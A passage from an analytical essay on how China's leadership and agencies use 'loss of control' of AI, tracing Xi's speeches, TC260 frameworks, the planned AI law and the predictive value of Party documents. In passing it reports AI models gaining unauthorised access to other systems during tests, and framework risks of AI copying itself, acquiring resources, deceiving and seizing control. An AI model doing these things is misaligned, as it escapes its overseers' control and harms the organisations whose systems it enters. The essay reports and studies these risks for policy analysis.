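可控 ("controllable") has an even looser meaning by itself. Arcesati notes that "control" in Chinese AI policy may mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In July Xi used the adjective twice, once in the title of his point on risk and once in the old formula of "safe, reliable and controllable" AI. The new element in the speech was 失控 ("loss of control"). The adjective and the phrase about human control were both so familiar that their appearance is very weak evidence that he had become more worried.

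### What analysts made of the speech

Arcesati calls the July sentence Xi's first known mention of loss of control specifically for AI. That fits the texts, since in January he was discussing technology in general. But neither the speech nor other signals from Beijing convince her that China's leaders are concerned about alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people want. She points to an essay in the Party's top theory journal, published the day before the speech, in which human control included preserving people's judgment and power in an age of AI. A society could lose control in that sense even if every AI model did exactly what its users asked.

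Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group puts more weight on where the words appeared. In the past, she writes, Chinese leaders left safety to the end of their remarks or mentioned it out of duty, whereas in July Xi gave the risks a prominent place. She also counts the speech of 8 July as part of a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". Her explanation is that safety seemed a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, but now that they are close to the frontier, a country that wants to lead has to engage with concerns that others share. She leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

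The order of the points only partly supports her. Risk came second of four in Shanghai, where Xi was addressing foreigners, but it came in the last point of both domestic speeches, fifth of five in January and sixth of six on 8 July. Still, Xi gave ethics and security two full paragraphs on 8 July, as many as most of his other points, so this was more than a token mention.

A speech to a foreign audience is weaker evidence of what a leader fears and better evidence of how he wants others to see his country. In *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), the Chinese Consulate General in Chicago describes Xi posing for photographs with heads of state and of international organisations. He was there to promote a new World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, and he promised developing countries 5,000 training places. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thinks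 he was addressing such countries rather than Washington, though CISS notes that Xi and Trump had agreed in May to hold government talks on AI. Xi stood to gain by sounding responsible, whatever he believed. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher, had argued in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025) that countries and companies promote accounts of AI risk that suit their own interests. The official translation also made Xi sound more responsible. In Chinese, he said that China gives equal weight to development and *anquan*, but in the official English China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". However, Chinese officials also have to study what Xi says to foreigners, and he had already used 失控 in front of the Politburo. He therefore did not use the word only for foreign audiences, although he may have applied it to AI only for them.

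Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects regulators to introduce more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release. She also noticed that Xi repeated his support for open-source AI, which companies publish for anyone to download and modify. She thinks Beijing is not ready to give up the opportunity created by the worldwide popularity of Chinese open models, even though the risk of releasing them grows as they improve.

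That support for open source counts against the most alarming interpretation of 失控. A developer cannot recall an open model once people have copied it, so a leader who thought AI models might soon escape human control would have a strong reason to keep them closed. But Xi might think that danger is still some years off, or accept it for the sake of influence abroad. Tighter rules would not settle the meaning either, because a government might test models for dangerous abilities or only for forbidden opinions.

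### The security minister's version

Chen Yixin's essay of 13 September did not mention human extinction. According to The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact on communist party* (2026), the first risk he raised was to the stability of Communist Party rule. A fake video of Xi or another senior leader could spread instantly and cause unrest. Chen also predicted that countries whose algorithms find targets faster would have the advantage in war. He wanted stronger Party control and government oversight of AI.

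*La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026), a commentary in the French journal Le Grand Continent, observes that Chen reused wording from Xi's Shanghai speech. Xi asked for AI to stay under human control but did not specify which humans, and for a security minister the obvious answer is the Party. Chen's reuse shows that a senior official could repeat Xi's language two months later and be thinking about deepfakes, though it does not prove that Xi meant the same thing in July.

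Chen's silence about rogue AI is weaker evidence than it looks, because his essay appeared in the Cyberspace Administration's publication. He had written for its magazine before. Jiang (2025), in *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*, reports an article from the previous September in which he called foreign efforts to hold back China's cyber industry the greatest external risk to its cybersecurity. Liu, in *From AI to to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure*, describes an earlier article in which he called online rumours the most prevalent hazard and warned of "cognitive warfare" that used AI. The 2026 essay continues these themes. The head of an intelligence service, writing for internet regulators, would probably have concentrated on propaganda and hacking even if his colleagues were very worried about frontier models.

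Chen's language can also mislead in the other direction. In April 2026 he wrote of AI's "tremendous impact" on "human civilization". The fuller quotation in Trivium China (2026) shows that he was discussing how armies had used AI in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, but quoted alone, the phrase would look like a warning about extinction.

Chen Zhimin, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, explained Xi's phrase differently in a *People's Daily* article in August, which *Qiushi*'s website reposted. He wrote that human control requires that algorithms do not replace people's value judgments and that nobody uses the technology to manipulate society. He quoted Xi's passage on risk at length but left out the sentence on loss of control. A signed article by an academic has little authority, but together with the minister's essay it shows that Party writers had no agreed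 explanation of "human control" that summer. Qing Yuan's *Qiushi* essay in November came much closer to the safety researchers' meaning.

### What Beijing called fearmongering

On 14 September, the day after Chen's essay, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" over AI. In a Straits Times column, Thorbecke presents this as a reply to Silicon Valley talk of AI destroying humanity. If that is right, it is evidence against the view that Xi had endorsed such fears in July.

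The state tabloid *Global Times* gave a different account of what Guo was rejecting. Chen Qingrui's report, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026), links Guo's words to remarks by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei had called for slower AI development, but only to the extent that American companies could keep their lead over China. Judging by the headline, the fear Guo was rejecting was largely fear of China.

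The same report takes the danger from AI itself quite seriously. It describes four incidents in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, and says that advanced AI is starting to act in ways its developers did not intend. One of its subheadings is "A 'winner' cannot escape safety risks". Such stories make American companies look careless, so *Global Times* had a reason to print them. Still, the editors saw no conflict between dismissing "fearmongering" and reporting that AI systems had exceeded their limits. Guo's remark is therefore good evidence that Beijing disliked Amodei's terms for a slowdown, but not that it thought loss of control was imaginary.

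### Tests that separate the meanings

Four features of a text help identify what "control" means in it: the grammatical object, the examples listed nearby, the remedy and the agency that has to act. The table gives typical signs of each meaning.

| What has gone wrong | Object | Examples nearby | Remedy | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system escapes human direction | Models, agents, AI systems | Deception, self-copying, resistance to shutdown | Tests before release, reliable ways to stop a system, limits on training | AI developers and whoever tests their models |
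| People misuse AI | Users, criminals, hostile states | Fraud, hacking, weapons | Checks on users, policing | Police, AI companies |
| AI weakens Party rule | Public opinion, online content | Deepfakes of leaders, rumours, cognitive warfare | Content rules, more Party supervision | Internet regulator, state security, propaganda offices |
| Technology outruns the rules | Technology, development, an industry | Ethical breaches, misuse of data | New laws, ethical standards, monitoring | The legislature and many ministries |
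| China depends on foreign suppliers | Chips, software, supply chains | Export bans | Domestic substitutes | Industry and science ministries |

The January passage belongs in the fourth row. It was about losing control of technology, its examples included ethics and data, and Xi asked for better coordination between ministries without naming any. Chen Yixin's essay belongs mostly in the third row, though it also covers hacking and warfare.

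The July speech is harder to place. Its sentence on loss of control has no object, although the topic is plainly AI. The only concrete dangers in the passage on risk are abuse and malicious use, which point to the second row. The proposed remedies of laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response would suit any of the first four rows. Xi was addressing other countries, so he gave no Chinese agency a task. The only signs of the first row are the word 失控, the mention of inherent risks and the question about thinking machines.

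Xi probably meant that AI systems might do things people do not want and cannot easily stop. That would include a frontier model escaping its makers' control, but nothing in the speech singles out that case. In judging the next such text, the remedy it proposes and the agency it makes responsible deserve the most weight, because a drafter can use a vivid term without committing anyone to act. If a domestic document required a named ministry to test models for attempts to avoid shutdown, there would be little doubt that its drafters meant models escaping human control.

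## Checking what followed the line

In spring 2025 an anonymous analyst wrote in ChinaTalk that the 2024 clause "has yet to bear any substantive fruit", and that Beijing's actions, not its words, would show whether it was serious about AI risk. Chinese bodies have since published frameworks, plans, standards, a legal amendment and several promises of an AI law. But some of these are little more than statements, and others might have come even if the plenum had never mentioned AI safety.

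### Six grades of follow-through

The table sorts what can follow a line, starting with what costs the state least.

| Grade | What to look for | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Officials, plans or journals reuse the wording | Almost nothing |
| A named agency | A document makes a particular body responsible | Rival agencies lose their claim to the subject |
| A standard | A committee publishes technical requirements, usually voluntary | Experts' time and bargaining with companies |
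| A binding rule | A law or regulation that companies must obey | Complaints from industry, slower products |
| Money and staff | A budget, posts, laboratories | Funds that other programmes wanted |
| Enforcement | Fines, withdrawn products, refused licences | Harm to companies that the state also wants to promote |

The order is rough, because a regulator can fine a company under an existing rule and a voluntary standard can matter more than a vague law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar in Beijing, said in a state television interview that no law compels companies to follow the newest AI safety framework, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they judge a company. The interview was reposted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

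The second grade matters because a promise tends to go nowhere when no capable agency is responsible for it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) warns that the planned AI talks between Washington and Beijing could become "a channel rather than a process" for this reason. Money and staff are the hardest grade for outsiders to check. Beijing advertises what it spends on promoting AI, including a national fund that the Chinese business magazine Caixin (2026) puts at 60 billion yuan, but its spending on oversight is much less visible.

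Years can pass between a rule and its enforcement. In November 2022 the Cyberspace Administration required digital watermarks on AI-generated video. Nearly two years later, China Media Project found that companies followed the rule unevenly, that some major ones removed all watermarks for paying subscribers, and that the authorities seemed to be ignoring this. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Administration punished apps including Jianying and Jimeng AI for labelling violations this year. The article's summary wrongly describes a voluntary framework as mandatory, so its report of penalties needs a second source.

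The grades measure effort regardless of subject. A fine for a missing watermark counts as enforcement but has nothing to do with a model escaping human control. A reader interested in loss of control also needs to check whether a measure covers that danger and whether it requires anything of the companies that build models.

### The attribution test

To judge whether a line led to a later measure, an analyst can ask three things.

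The easiest check is whether the drafters of a later policy cite the line. Chinese policy documents often open by naming the higher text they carry out. A citation doesn't prove that the line led to the policy, because officials also cite a recent Decision to lend weight to something they already wanted. But if the drafters name a different text, the analyst needs a good reason to credit the line instead.

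The next part of the test is whether the measure came from the body responsible for the line. This part is weak for the 2024 clause because the clause names no ministry, though the Cyberspace Administration is the best candidate.

The hardest question is whether the measure would have come without the line. This can't be tested directly, but earlier drafts, older plans, foreign events and new technology all offer clues. A line from 2024 can't have started a project that began in 2023, though it may have sped it up.

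A measure can fail this test and still be good evidence of concern. If Beijing regulated frontier models because one of them had caused an accident, the regulation would reveal a lot about its priorities, but it wouldn't show that the 2024 clause had any predictive value.

### What China has published since July 2024

| Date | Measure | Legal force | Covers loss of control? | Requires anything of developers? |
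|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework | None, guidance | Yes, as the last risk listed | No |
| February 2025 | China AI Safety and Development Association | None, a network of institutions | Yes, as a subject for discussion | No |
| August 2025 | AI Plus opinions | An instruction to governments and ministries | Not by name | Nothing directly |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | None, guidance | Yes | No |
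| October 2025 | Cybersecurity Law amendment | National law | Not by name | Nothing new on AI |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | A plan that directs governments | Mostly general safety mechanisms | Nothing directly |
| 2026 | Rule on AI companions | Binding regulation | No | Yes, mainly to protect children |
| 2026 | Report proposing standards for agents | None yet | In part, through risks from autonomous agents | No |
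| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | None, guidance | Yes, as one of five principles | No |
| November 2026 | Statement on faster AI legislation | None, a promise | Not by name | No |

The texts that deal most directly with loss of control are all voluntary. Only the rule on AI companions places new duties on companies, and it concerns a different danger.

### The framework of September 2024

On 9 September 2024, less than two months after the plenum, the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 published its AI Safety Governance Framework. China Media Project presented it as a first look at the oversight system the plenum had called for, and in places wrote as if the framework were that system.

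TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) gives a different origin. Its opening paragraph says it was written to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, the diplomatic text of October 2023. The paragraph does not mention the plenum.

The answers to the other two questions don't establish the link either. TC260 works under the Cyberspace Administration, so the framework did come from a likely agency. But seven weeks is very little time for a committee to sort dozens of risks, agree on remedies and produce a text in two languages, so the work probably began before the plenum met. China Media Project itself notes that the 2023 initiative had already suggested an oversight system for AI. The simplest explanation is that the clause and the framework both grew out of the initiative and neither caused the other.

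The China Media Project's reading has some merit. TC260 was also writing for foreigners, who might take a diplomatic initiative better than a Party Decision, so the drafters could have left out the plenum from tact. But two years later, when there was no longer a reason for tact, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice in Chinese for Chinese readers, gave the same origin for the first two versions of the framework.

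The contents are more alarming than anything in the clause. They include a risk that AI might acquire resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. This risk is listed last, under ethics, after discrimination and changing attitudes to work and childbirth. The matching remedies include emergency controls for AI in important sectors and measures against biased outputs, but none specifically addresses a system that copies itself.

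Elsewhere in the document, TC260 makes its most demanding proposal, which is to register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass a certain threshold and to require that they have safety protections from design to maintenance. It gives no figure for the threshold. Such a rule would apply to the developers of the most capable models, so it is worth looking for in later texts.

### What existed by spring 2025

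Several other things had happened before ChinaTalk gave its verdict, most of them described in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, endorsed voluntary commitments to fund safety teams and test their models. In January TC260 published a draft map of 24 current and future standards, including some planned ones on loss of control. One planned guide concerned "guardrails" against that risk, but Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was working on it.

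The China AI Safety and Development Association appeared in February 2025 at the AI summit in Paris. Its founding members include Tsinghua and Peking universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks close to the government. It describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes abroad. Many observers had expected the clause to lead to roughly this kind of body.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), however, traces the idea for the association to a group of Chinese policy entrepreneurs with international connections. After the Bletchley summit of 2023 and the creation of the British and American institutes, they wanted a body that could discuss frontier risks abroad and still fit China's domestic politics. The clause may have helped them get permission, because it gave them a Central Committee text to cite. ChinaTalk considered the association mostly a talk shop for dealing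 with foreigners, and the association has no power over developers.

The revised National Emergency Response Plan, also from February 2025, is more likely to have followed from the clause. It lists AI safety among the risks to monitor, alongside animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies. The Decision places AI in a similar list, and Concordia AI regards the plan as building on the plenum. The previous version dated from 2005, so a revision was due regardless of the plenum, but it did not have to include AI. The plan prepares officials for an emergency and places no requirements on developers.

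The clause was also sometimes repeated directly. In December 2024 a scholar at a think tank with close ties to the security authorities cited the Decision as a reason to expect AI safety to be a "key area of work for the next five years".

ChinaTalk's verdict was therefore fair if "substantive fruit" means a duty on developers, but a little harsh if the phrase also covers preparations inside the government. The verdict also came early, nine months after the plenum. In March 2025 the legislature's Standing Committee had promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI.

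### The AI Plus opinions and the Cybersecurity Law

In August 2025 the government told every province and ministry to spread AI through the economy, under a programme called AI Plus. The State Council (2025) set a target of over 70 percent penetration for new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and over 90 percent by 2030. "Security capability" is the last of the document's 14 numbered points and has no target. The dangers it lists are opaque models, hallucinations and algorithmic bias.

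That point also calls for systems of technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. The wording is the same as in Xi's remarks to the Politburo four months earlier, which CSIS prints, so the drafters probably took it from there. Officials were apparently now meant to carry out Xi's more specific version, which makes it harder to credit the clause with anything that followed. The opinions also name the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) to coordinate the programme. The NDRC is China's economic planner, so the choice fits a programme for growth better than one for safety.

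TC260 revised its framework in September 2025. Wen Yuheng said in the 华侨网 interview that the new version paid more attention to AI's indirect effects, such as those on employment and ethics, and added principles for trustworthy AI.

In October the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law to add a clause on AI. No other measure in the table has a higher legal rank, yet Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that the clause created no new legal requirements. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told Legal Daily (2026) that it provided a solid legal basis for trustworthy, reliable and controllable AI. Both may be right, because a law can give regulators a basis for later rules without imposing any duties itself.

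The Cybersecurity Law amendment is easier to attribute to the plenum document than most measures are. The document mentioned cybersecurity and AI in the same sentence, and 15 months later the legislature added AI to the law. However, regulators had been working on the amendment since 2022, so the plenum's clause could explain only why the amendment covers AI.

### Children, agents and the 2026 plan

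The 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 was a good opportunity to attach a target or a budget to AI oversight. In DigiChina's forum on the plan, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan, and observed that the plan repeatedly called for faster development and use. Paul Triolo noted that it also calls for exploring artificial general intelligence. The plan's safety content was mostly general. The plan is weak evidence of the clause's influence in any case, because a five-year plan was due in 2026 and could hardly have ignored AI safety.

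Regulators were stricter about chatbots that act as friends or lovers. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a final regulation that requires different modes for different ages and parental consent for children under 14, and bans virtual partners for minors. Regulators softened several other requirements before issuing the final version. The rule shows that Chinese regulators can impose detailed duties on AI companies when they see a concrete harm, but it has no bearing on loss of control.

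AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, are closer to what safety researchers worry about. The state's work on them has mostly been preparatory. Concordia AI reports that a major standards body published a 90-page study of agent safety, which maps 11 threats and proposes eight new standards. A proposed standard can take years to finish, and many Chinese standards are voluntary even then. Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) reports that a vice minister put the number of "key" AI standards at nearly 200 in August, but that total covers the whole industry.

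State-backed testing has moved faster. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that in February 2026 a think tank under the industry ministry added self-awareness, deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark. This is technical work on the danger that TC260 had only listed in 2024. But publishing a benchmark does not stop a company from releasing a model that does badly on it.

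China's highest court may have done more to change developers' incentives. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains an opinion from the Supreme People's Court on harm caused by AI. If generative AI that is only software causes harm, its provider is liable only if it was at fault. According to the official commentary, the more autonomous a system is, the more care its developer and provider owe relative to its users. The court treats robots more strictly. A company that releases a badly supervised agent therefore has more to fear than before. But liability applies after the damage is done, and it is a poor tool against a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

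### Framework 3.0

The strongest official language on loss of control is in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026. The 2024 version had four principles, none of them about loss of control. The new one has a fifth, "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控), and a nine-page appendix on managing the risks of agents. *Framework 3.0* says in its preface that AI is showing signs of improving itself recursively, and that people should be alert to whether its speed and direction will exceed human prediction and control.

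The preface also shows which line Framework 3.0 was following. Its first sentence matches, almost word for word, a passage in the state broadcaster CCTV's account of Xi's July speech (2026). The preface also mentions the "four questions of the times" that Xi had posed in Shanghai and takes one of his headings as the guiding principle. On the first part of the attribution test, Framework 3.0 therefore belongs to the July 2026 speech and not to the clause. The speech explains the framework's language better than its existence, since TC260 had published a version each September and would probably have published a third anyway.

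The Cyberspace Administration guided the drafting, which suggests that China's main AI regulator now accepts loss of control as part of its remit. Concordia AI also reported in September that the regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-related biological risks. However, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of the Shanghai conference in July, found Chinese authorities still focused on information security and politically sensitive content, and described proposals about loss of control as unlikely to gain support. The regulator may have changed its mind over the summer, but more likely it added loss of control to its documents while its inspectors kept checking for the older concerns.

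### The promise of a law

On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, told reporters that China would speed up a "foundational, comprehensive" AI law and establish safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI. Caixin noted that China still had no national law specifically on AI.

Officials had made similar promises before Wang's statement. The NDRC had promised on 31 July to speed up the AI law, according to TMTPost (2026), a technology news site. The State Council's legislative plan, published on 11 May, had used similar words, and the justice minister had said in the spring that work on AI legislation would go faster this year. The State Council had also listed a draft AI law in its 2023 plan, a year before the plenum. On the day of Wang's statement, Eastmoney (2026) also reported his remark that several AI safety incidents had occurred around the world in 2026. Those incidents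 are a more recent reason for urgency than a clause from 2024.

The legislature has been more cautious than the ministries. Its 2026 plan, which Legal Daily quotes, calls for the relevant bodies to get on with research and drafting, and leaves deliberation to be arranged "as circumstances permit" (视情安排审议). That goes further than the "legislative research" of 2025 but still sets no date.

It is also unclear whether the law would deal with loss of control. Its subject in both plans is the "healthy development" of AI, and Zhi told Legal Daily that it should emphasize innovation and growth. Local bills give some idea of what the law might contain. *Liaowang* (2026), a state news magazine, surveyed drafts in places such as Jiangsu, Hangzhou and Guangdong, and found that all were framed as laws to promote the industry. Several would require providers of generative AI to prevent illegal content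 and prepare for emergencies.

*Liaowang* raises the need to keep AI under human control, and adds that recent reports of agents behaving untrustworthily in training have made it more urgent. Its main example of a response is a clause in the Jiangsu draft that would let people affected by an algorithm's decision in fields such as medicine, finance or justice demand an explanation they can understand. This would help someone who had been refused a loan, but would do little to stop a model that was trying to copy itself to another server.

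### Whether ChinaTalk's verdict still holds

"No substantive fruit" is now too strong a description of Chinese policy on loss of control. State-backed testers measure it, a standards committee has made preventing it a principle, and the main regulator has endorsed the committee's text. The phrase is more accurate as a description of what the 2024 clause produced. The clause's most plausible results are the emergency plan and the Cybersecurity Law, and neither gives developers a new duty. The measures that come closest to addressing frontier risk cite the 2023 initiative or echo Xi's later speeches. None of the measures discussed here is a binding rule requiring developers to prevent loss of control.

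This could still change, because the Decision's measures have until 2029. The lack of a rule is evidence against official concern only to the extent that a concerned government would have issued one by now. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaders who were serious about loss of control had a 5 percent chance of issuing a binding rule on it by the end of 2024, 35 percent by the end of 2026 and 90 percent by the end of 2029. Suppose that leaders who had approved the clause as routine language had chances of 2, 10 and 30 percent. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely, and saw no rule, should put the chance that the leaders were serious at 49 percent at the end of 2024, 42 percent at the end of 2026 and 13 percent at the end of 2029.

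The real numbers are unknown, but there are good reasons to think a Chinese government that took the risk seriously would still be slow to make binding rules. Zhi describes the usual path as rules for particular fields first, then a unified law when conditions are ripe. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor writing in the DigiChina forum, explains that the Five-Year Plan endorses "trigger-based regulation", in which officials let a technology develop and step in when concrete risks appear. That approach is alarming for a danger that might not allow a second attempt. It also means that a risk with no visible harm so far would be among the last to get a binding rule, even if officials took it seriously.

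The argument from slowness gets weaker each year, and the rule on AI companions has already weakened it by showing that regulators don't always wait for a general law. Officials have to report the Decision's tasks as complete by 2029, but they could report this one as complete by pointing to the voluntary frameworks. The draft of the national law, when it appears, will be better evidence than any such report. The first things to check are whether the draft includes the registration threshold that TC260 proposed in 2024, and whether a developer that crosses it has to do more than fill in a form.

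## How well brief phrases have predicted policy

The Party has reported a Decision's tasks as complete before. The Third Plenum of November 2013 set a 2020 deadline for its reforms, and on the last day of 2020 the government reported that officials had launched 2,485 reform programmes and "generally" finished the work on schedule. The Council on Geostrategy's *Plateau China*, a ten-year review of those reforms, finds this claim unconvincing because Party leaders kept calling for many of the same reforms afterwards.

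The 2013 Decision is a good test case for the 2024 clause. Like the document containing that clause, it came from a Third Plenum under Xi and contains hundreds of measures, and enough time has passed to see what became of the 2013 measures.

### A line that became law and a line that stalled

In the 2013 Decision, the Communist Party of China (2013) said it would let couples have two children if either parent was an only child. Treasury & Risk's *China Vows Big Expansion of Economic Freedom* (2013) reported the line along with promises on farmland and private investment. The legislature's Standing Committee approved the change on 28 December, less than seven weeks after the plenum. At the end of 2015, the leadership allowed all couples two children. According to the text in Qiushi, that later decision carried out the "spirit" of the 2012 Party Congress and four plenums, including the one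 in 2013. Such a long list gives little indication of which meetings mattered.

The line on children was easy to interpret because it announced a decision the leaders had already made and specified who could do what.

The line on property tax was vaguer, calling for faster legislation and for reform "at an appropriate time" (加快房地产税立法并适时推进改革). Shanghai and Chongqing had levied such a tax on a trial basis since 2011. In the week of the plenum, Ruan's *Leaders remain undecided on property tax* quoted a senior researcher involved in reform planning as saying that the leaders had not agreed on extending the trials to other cities.

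China's leaders were still hesitating over a property tax in the early 2020s. The Five-Year Plan for 2021–25 mentioned property tax legislation, but the legislature once again left it off its agenda (Chen, *Property Tax Gets No Mention in China's 2021 Legislative Program*, 2021). The tax suddenly looked likely that October, when Xi singled it out in a *Qiushi* essay and the legislature authorised five-year trials, with the places and rates to be decided later (BOFIT, *China's property taxation experiments continue*, 2021). Five months later, the premier's annual report did not mention property market reform (The Diplomat, *What Doomed China's Much-Anticipated Property Market Reform Plan*, 2022). By late 2023 the new trials were on hold.

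An analyst who ranked sources by authority would have been confident about the property tax in late 2021. A Decision, a Five-Year Plan, an essay by Xi and a vote of the legislature all backed it. The Council on Geostrategy suggests two reasons this was not enough: many officials own several homes that they could not have bought on their salaries, and ordinary families had put their savings into property that was losing value.

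Clearly worded promises can also fail. The same Decision promised to lift all restrictions on registering as a resident of a small town or city. People in China get schooling and health care where they are registered. In 2017 two economists at a think tank under the state planning commission found minimal progress on residence reform. Local governments could not afford the services, which in one district of Beijing would have cost about a million yuan for each new resident. But Xi followed through on the Decision's military chapter, reorganising the army's command structure from 2015. He controls the army directly and did not need local governments to pay.

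In these four cases, the size of a measure's burden and who had to bear it explain the outcome better than the wording does. The 2024 clause reads more like the tax line than the one on children, since it doesn't specify who must do what. But AI oversight would not tax anyone's savings or require every county to pay for new schools. Its most likely opponents are AI companies and the officials who promote them, and they may be easier to overrule than millions of homeowners.

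### How many lines the Party carried out

No tracker of the 2013 reforms gives the share of single lines that became policy, and counts of the reforms themselves differ. The Council on Geostrategy counts 380 items in the Decision's 60 sections, while South China Morning Post's *How China's reforms went from arms wide open to an 'eternal theme'* (2024) counts 336 tasks. The official total of 2,485 covers the programmes that officials launched to carry out the reforms.

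In 2014 Chinese media reported that work had begun on 31 of the 60 reforms, including the one on children. However, China Focus' *Reform in 31 Flavors* noted that for many of the 31, the only achievement listed was a new document.

Foreign trackers became less hopeful over time. In 2014 Asia Society's *The Third Plenum Roadmap* saw evidence of follow-through and called the Decision "a starting point, not an empty text". Its main example was a fiscal reform plan that the leaders had approved that June, with the major tasks due by 2016. In early 2016 the US-China Business Council's *Economic Reform Scorecard* found limited progress and no improvement since the previous September. By autumn 2017 Asia Society's *Explore the Reforms* reported mixed results at best in five of ten areas. The planning commission's economists summed up the fiscal effort as "loud thunder, sparse rain" and judged that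 only one of the plan's three parts was largely in place.

About half of the reforms had produced some activity within a year or so, and about half of the areas that one tracker followed had made little progress after four years. These results are the closest thing to a base rate, but they don't justify giving a clause on AI safety a 50 percent chance of being carried out. The trackers chose economic reforms that mattered to foreign businesses, and they scored broad areas in which one success could hide several failures. The more useful finding is that documents came quickly after 2013 but results often did not, so the number of AI frameworks and plans published since 2024 may be a poor guide to results.

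### Two study sessions that came before action

ChinaTalk gives two examples of Politburo study sessions that preceded government action. The first, in 2019, was on blockchain, the record-keeping technology behind bitcoin. The industry ministry quoted the session in its 2021 "guiding opinions" on the subject. The second, in July 2023, was on the "governance of military affairs". Nine generals lost their positions that December, and more lost theirs in 2024.

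The blockchain session was a fair guide to what the ministry would promote, but traders read too much into it. They saw correctly that the leadership was interested in the technology, but wrongly took Xi's praise for it as good news for Bitcoin, whose price jumped in the days after his remarks. In September 2021 China's central bank declared cryptocurrency transactions illegal.

The military example is weaker as a prediction, because a session on military governance could equally have come before a reform of budgets or purchasing. A reader in July 2023 might reasonably have expected Xi to tighten his control of the army, but the title gave no sign that nine generals would be removed.

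Xi has presided over more than a hundred study sessions. ChinaTalk's author picked these two because action followed, and used them to show what sessions sometimes lead to, not how often they do. Calculating a success rate would require listing all the sessions, deciding in advance what counts as action and how soon it must come, and then checking each one. The standard would matter a great deal, because officials quote Xi so often that almost any session will eventually turn up in some ministry's paper.

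### The Policy Change Index

The most ambitious attempt to predict Chinese policy from official text is the Policy Change Index, which Chan and Zhong (2018), in *Reading China*, built from 1.9 million *People's Daily* articles published between 1946 and early 2019. They trained a model to predict whether an article had appeared on the front page, as about 12 percent had.

The model learns from five years of the newspaper at a time. Chan and Zhong hold back a fifth of those articles to test it, then test it again on the quarter that follows. They score both tests with a measure called F1, which combines two things: how many of the articles that the model put on the front page were really there, and how many of the real front-page articles it found. The index for a quarter is the gap between the two scores:

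PCI = |F1(past five years) − F1(new quarter)|

If the model scored 0.75 on the old articles and 0.55 on the new ones (invented numbers), the index would be the difference, 0.20. A large difference suggests that the editors have changed their priorities.

The model's performance can rise or fall. Before 1993, reformers and conservatives in the Party were quarrelling, so the front page was hard to predict. In the first quarter of 1993 the model suddenly did much better, because articles in favour of markets were reaching the front page reliably. The leadership announced a broad programme of market reform that November. In early 2004 the model did worse, because articles on rural support and welfare were moving to the front. To find out which subjects had caused a change in performance, Chan and Zhong had to sample articles and sort them by hand.

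They report that the index rose sharply months before the Great Leap Forward of 1958, the reforms of 1978, the speed-up of reform in 1993 and its slowdown from 2004. It gave no warning of the Cultural Revolution in 1966 or the economic stimulus of 2008, and missed the crackdown of 1989 and the pause in reform that followed. They found no major false alarms.

This record is impressive, but less so than it looks. Chan and Zhong took their list of events from histories written afterwards. They also acknowledge in a footnote that the model's representation of Chinese words came from the newspaper's whole run up to 2017, so even its results for 1960 drew on some information about later language. Their forecast from spring 2019 is better evidence because they made it in advance. They wrote that China was unlikely to make major concessions on its economic system in trade talks with the United States.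 The talks fell through two weeks after the index had indicated this, according to Zhong (2024) in *How the Policy Change Index Can Help Us Understand China's Next Moves*. The forecast was right, but it predicted that China would not change its policy.

The index can't test a single clause. It gives one number per quarter, during which the newspaper prints thousands of articles, and an entire Decision would make up only a handful of them. AI risk would affect the index only if many articles about it moved on or off the front page.

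The policy changes that were not predicted are more relevant to AI. According to Chan and Zhong, Mao prepared the Cultural Revolution in secret, the 2008 stimulus was a response to a foreign financial crisis, and the government did not want to discuss 1989. Strict rules on frontier AI might well follow an accident, as the stimulus followed the crisis, and in that case reading party documents beforehand would not reveal them.

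### Instructions that are vague on purpose

Yuen Yuen Ang, a political economist at Johns Hopkins University, studies how clearly China's leaders tell officials what to do. She argues that Beijing deliberately mixes clear and vague orders, whereas many scholars have thought that it governs largely through slogans and vague orders. Her original scheme sorted central directives by whether they clearly authorise something, clearly forbid it or leave the matter open.

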